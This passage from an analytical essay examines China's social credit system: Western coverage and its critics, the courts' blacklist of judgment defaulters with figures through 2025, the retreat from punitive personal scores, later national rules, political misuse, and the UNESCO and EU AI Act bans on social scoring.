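Loubere and Brehm had a different objection to the Western coverage. They argued that headlines in The Economist about a "digital totalitarian state" made scoring look like something only the Communist Party could have thought of. Affirm, a lender in San Francisco, had been trying out social media data on car buyers since 2013. Lenddo, a company in Hong Kong, told people's Facebook friends when they missed a payment. The Economist had praised lenders in poor countries for using psychometric tests and personal data only months before it warned about China. On the legal site Verfassungsblog, Siems and Mac Síthigh similarly suggested treating China as a "normal country" that was experimenting with ratings.

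Unlike Daum, who corrected the facts, Loubere and Brehm shared the belief that a score was coming and disagreed about what it meant. They wrote that the planned system would "assign ratings to individuals". Like Botsman, they thought scoring would spread well beyond China, but she presented China as the future of the West, while they thought the West was already doing much of this scoring.

Other writers saw prejudice in the coverage. Adam Greenfield, who writes about technology and cities, complained in *Sincerity Systems* that Western accounts included few Mandarin speakers and a good deal of hyperbole, and that they sometimes took on "a Sinophobic tenor". He thought they relied on a division between "us" and "them", as though the controls on Chinese people were of a scarier kind than those on everyone else. Marianne von Blomberg and Chuncheng Liu named the problem in the title of their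 2025 paper, *Techno-orientalism in the US media*. Techno-orientalism is the habit of picturing Asian societies as technically advanced and somehow less than human.

The charge only partly fits Botsman. Her image of Orwell meeting Pavlov's dogs is in that style, and she described Chinese citizens as the subjects of an experiment that mostly did not exist. But she had also said she worried about her "Western lens", and her main point was that "they" and "we" were heading toward the same outcome.

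Daum's objection is more damaging to Botsman because it concerns how exaggeration affects Western readers. He argued in 2019 that if China stands for the extreme, anything less invasive starts to look acceptable, and people stop noticing what their own governments and companies are doing. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu*, a post about von Blomberg's research, is kinder, crediting the unfounded stories with helping to start "a long-overdue debate" about data protection outside China. Botsman wanted that debate, as she wrote about China largely to make Western readers more careful with companies like Facebook and Google. If Daum is right, her account may have had the opposite effect on some of them.

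## The Chinese system from 2019 to 2026, and bans on social scoring abroad

In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the research institute MERICS, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) found that China ended 2020 with a collection of blacklists, company ratings and compliance files rather than a citizen score. They found that 47 institutions were helping to shape the system. They did not expect a single score to come later.

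It is less clear whether officials had met the goals of the Planning Outline. In the Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'*, Daum and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said that most of the plan had been put in place. MERICS rated progress lower because departments were still bad at sharing data. Only 10 to 25% of the records in various sectors' blacklist databases reached the central databases, so a national score calculated from the central databases would have left out most of the records. Some model cities published their lists as spreadsheets or even as pictures.

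In late 2016 the State Council said it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system", according to Brussee in *China's social credit score*. Daum's statement that no high-level document mentions a score therefore seems too strong. The document also makes Botsman's forecast, written less than a year later, look less foolish. But a plan to explore a scoring system is much weaker than a plan to make one compulsory by 2020, and within three years the central government had turned against punishing people for low scores.

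Officials also focused much more on companies than on individuals. In MERICS's collection of national and provincial documents from 2003 to 2020, 73.3% of mentions of a target group were of companies and 10.3% were of individuals. These percentages measure what officials wrote about, not who was punished. But customs did inspect companies with bad records far more often. In 2019 the inspection rate was 84.76% for "discredited" companies and 2.44% for ordinary ones, according to The Diplomat's *China's Social Credit System: Speculation vs. Reality* (2021).

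### A debtor on the courts' blacklist

For individuals, the system mostly means the courts' blacklist of people who default on court judgments. If a borrower doesn't repay a loan after a court orders it, the lender can ask the court to enforce the order, and the court then looks for the borrower's money. An official of the top court told China Daily that more than ten agencies help with the search, including the police, the central bank and the civil aviation authority.

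The next step should depend on what the court finds. If the man has assets and is avoiding payment, the court can blacklist him after notifying him and giving the legal basis. In its annual work report for 2025, the Supreme People's Court (2026) repeated that courts do not list people who really have no assets, and said that courts give a grace period to debtors who are willing to pay and may be able to. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because debtors who are hiding money also claim to have none.

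Once a defaulter is on the list, anyone can look up his name and identity card number online. He can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, go to star-rated hotels or golf courses, buy property, go on holiday or pay for an expensive private school. The theory is that he should pay his debts before he buys luxuries. By 2019 the top court had agreements with 60 government bodies to punish defaulters jointly, according to China Daily's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt*.

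The courts sometimes lift the spending limits temporarily. One debtor had them lifted by claiming he needed medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble, and was prosecuted and convicted. His case was extreme, but Chinese courts convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to carry out judgments.

Debtors usually get off the list by paying or reaching a settlement. A court in Anhui thought a food supply company could recover, so it arranged a settlement and let the company keep trading. The company eventually repaid 9 million yuan. Debtors who don't pay can stay on the list for years.

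Some penalties are badly out of proportion, as Botsman and several of her critics complained. MERICS cites a Wuhan case in which courts barred someone from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, about the price of a cheap domestic flight.

### How many people are on it

Published totals for the blacklist conflict, partly because they count different things. The top court's March 2019 figure of 13.22 million was the number of cases in which it had ever published a defaulter's details. The yearly figures count listings, so a person who defaults in two cases can appear twice.

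In 2025 the courts made 2.34 million new listings and restored debtors' credit in 2.67 million instances, according to a March 2026 state television report by Xi Danni on the top court's figures. For 2024, Zhitong Finance (2025) gives 2.46 million new listings and 2.82 million restorations. Some English-language sources give a much lower count of about 200,000 people added by September 2025. That count may refer to a narrower list, but it can't be the national total.

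The number of people on the blacklist fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade*. The top court reported a further fall of 5.2% in 2025, but its work report doesn't include the number remaining. Restorations exceeded new listings by 330,000 that year. If that difference accounts for the whole fall, about six million people were on the list at the start of 2025. This is only a rough guess, because of the double counting and because names can also come off the list in other ways.

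Drinhausen and Brussee estimated that the authorities blacklisted only 0.15 to 0.3% of citizens and 1 to 2% of companies each year from 2018 to 2020. The courts' 2.34 million listings in 2025 come to about 0.17% of the population, so the estimate for citizens still looks about right. In the government's 28 model cities, judgment defaulters made up 70 to 90% of all blacklistings.

Blacklists cover a small share of China's 1.4 billion people, but that is still millions, and many more worry about being added. In a Chinese newspaper's survey that MERICS cites, 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

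### The end of punishment by points

In July 2019 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry that leads on social credit with the central bank, said local governments could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Only a breach of a formal legal document could justify a penalty. Chinese state media had already criticised some local scores for restricting people's legal rights or tracking behaviour unrelated to credit.

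The cities complied fairly quickly. Wenzhou had ambitious plans in 2014, but the scheme it released in 2019 offered only encouragement. Rongcheng, where people who broke the rules could once lose government jobs, made its scheme opt-in in 2021 and removed the penalties. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes.

Suzhou came closest to Botsman's guess about judging people's behaviour inside video games. The city planned to work with gaming platforms and take points from residents who cheated in online games, but it never carried out the plan. In Weihai, officials decided to leave jaywalking, red lights and parking fees out of the city's score.

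Few residents seem to have cared. By the time of MERICS's report, about 5% of people in Xiamen, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou had activated their accounts, and fewer used them regularly. Each city had its own criteria, and apart from a couple of conversion agreements, scores from one city didn't count in another.

Scoring is more likely to continue for companies than for individuals. Brussee reported that the market regulator planned to grade companies from A to D nationwide, to help inspectors decide which to watch more closely. In Zhejiang, companies could already look up an overall credit score. Alibaba had the highest possible score while the government was pursuing it for monopolistic behaviour, which lends some support to Daum's view that a score combining everything would be of little use.

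### Limits, and a law that has not arrived

The central government also tried to stop local officials from adding whatever they liked to people's records. In 2020 the NDRC issued guidance telling cities not to record petitioning, unpaid property fees or running a red light. Late that year the State Council said officials should not create new blacklists ad hoc and should use blacklists only for serious harm.

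Two national lists followed in December 2021. One listed what could count as public credit information, and excluded religious belief and petitioning. The other listed the permitted penalties, and forbade agencies to go beyond what national laws and regulations allowed. Daum (2021), in *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, read the drafts as describing a "bureaucratic interface" for existing law. That is a good description of what the central government wanted, but the lists were necessary because local officials had been using social credit to go beyond existing law.

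In November 2022 the NDRC published a draft law on social credit. Brussee complained in a later book that it copied parts of earlier documents and settled nothing new, and the media scholar Haiqing Yu called it a patchwork. China still seems to have no such law. When officials issued national measures on credit repair (*信用修复管理办法*) in late 2025, they named two policy documents as the basis. They would surely have named a social credit law too if one existed.

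Policy has continued without it. In March 2025 the General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (2025) issued joint opinions that describe social credit as a basic institution of the market economy. Their first detailed instructions concern government itself. Departments that break promises made in procurement or in attracting investment are to have the breach recorded and face limits when they apply for public funds.

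The same document says public and market credit information should be integrated. This is relevant to Botsman's worry about officials and companies pooling what they know. But it doesn't amount to a plan for a citizen score, since lenders and regulators have ordinary reasons to want each other's records.

According to the NDRC and People's Bank of China's explanation, the 2025 directory of public credit information sets fairly tight limits on what officials can record. It permits 13 categories, such as court judgments, licences and the performance of contracts, and public bodies may not add others unless a law or a central policy document allows it. The exception for central policy is large, because the Party and the State Council can widen the list whenever they choose. The limits also don't apply to private companies.

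The most recent rules mainly make it easier to recover from a bad record. Under the repair measures, most people and companies that have corrected a violation may apply to have the record removed from public view, and agencies must then stop sharing it and lift the penalties. The People's Bank of China (2025) separately offered a one-time amnesty in its lending registry. It hides overdue debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan each, if the borrower repaid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers didn't have to apply.

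### Evidence of political use

Officials have still used social credit for political ends. MERICS reports that authorities in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin. During the pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. Neither case required a score, because officials could use blacklisting against people who were causing them trouble.

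It is hard to say how often local governments use social credit to punish protesters or journalists. The Stanford brief that counted at least ten local governments with penalties for petitioners and protesters was a summary of Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022). That paper, *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, measured public opinion, not how often officials imposed such punishments. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, a brief from SCCEI, says that the behaviour that damages people's records "often" includes protesting or spreading unapproved information online. Ten governments are enough to show a real problem, but too few to establish "often" in a country with hundreds of cities. The survey in the SCCEI brief also dates from early 2020, before most of the national limits.

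Xu and his colleagues ran an experiment with 750 college students in three regions of China. Telling students that the government could use social credit for repression reduced their support for the system, by 12% according to SCCEI. Telling them that it helped to keep social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had already heard that many times. Of the 650 state media reports the researchers examined, only 2.8% included anything negative about the system.

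They also surveyed 2,028 internet users across the country, and found more support among those who had learned about social credit from state media. This second result is weaker, because people who already trust the government may watch more state television. But the experiment is a good reason to be cautious about the approval Botsman heard from the Chinese people she interviewed, since some of them might have minded the system more if they had known more about it.

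In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a paper warning that artificial intelligence could turn China's social credit system from a tool for managing risk into one for monitoring behaviour. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account of the paper. Lin calls the present system fragmented, with only a limited number of cities rating their residents' behaviour. But he argues that the shift could happen if agencies feed large amounts of personal data into artificial intelligence to predict what people will do. Such ratings could affect how a hospital, a lender or a welfare office treats someone, even without changing that person's legal rights.

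Lin's main example of current practice is a platform in Anhui that combines government data to find poor households and offer them help. This use is about as benign as such a system gets, but the same methods could identify other kinds of people. China's revised law on administrative penalties, from January 2021, provides some protection by requiring officials to review machine-collected evidence. MERICS took this as a sign that Beijing was wary of automating punishment. Lin's paper is a forecast, like Botsman's article, but it starts from a more accurate account of what exists.

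MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring programmes. It said police data platforms and camera networks cover almost the whole country and face far fewer limits than social credit does.

### UNESCO and the European Union

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence. It advises that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't define social scoring.

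China joined in adopting it, which Brussee thought must have puzzled anyone who believed the citizen score existed. The Chinese government gave up very little on scoring, because it had already restricted the practice two years earlier. The wording on mass surveillance is much harder to reconcile with what the government does.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more precise and carries heavy fines. Since February 2025 it has banned some AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered only public authorities, but the final law also covers companies.

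Neither text names China. Brussee quotes alarmed descriptions of Chinese social credit from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, so some people debating technology in those years had it in mind. This does not show that the drafters wrote the ban in response to the Chinese system.

The two kinds of treatment described in the AI Act resemble what Botsman, Creemers and Daum all disliked about the blacklists. But the ban would probably not cover a European copy of the courts' blacklist, because a court adds each name after a particular case, without an AI system evaluating anyone. The ban would be much more likely to apply to a company that used AI to score people on their shopping and their friends, and sold the scores to landlords.
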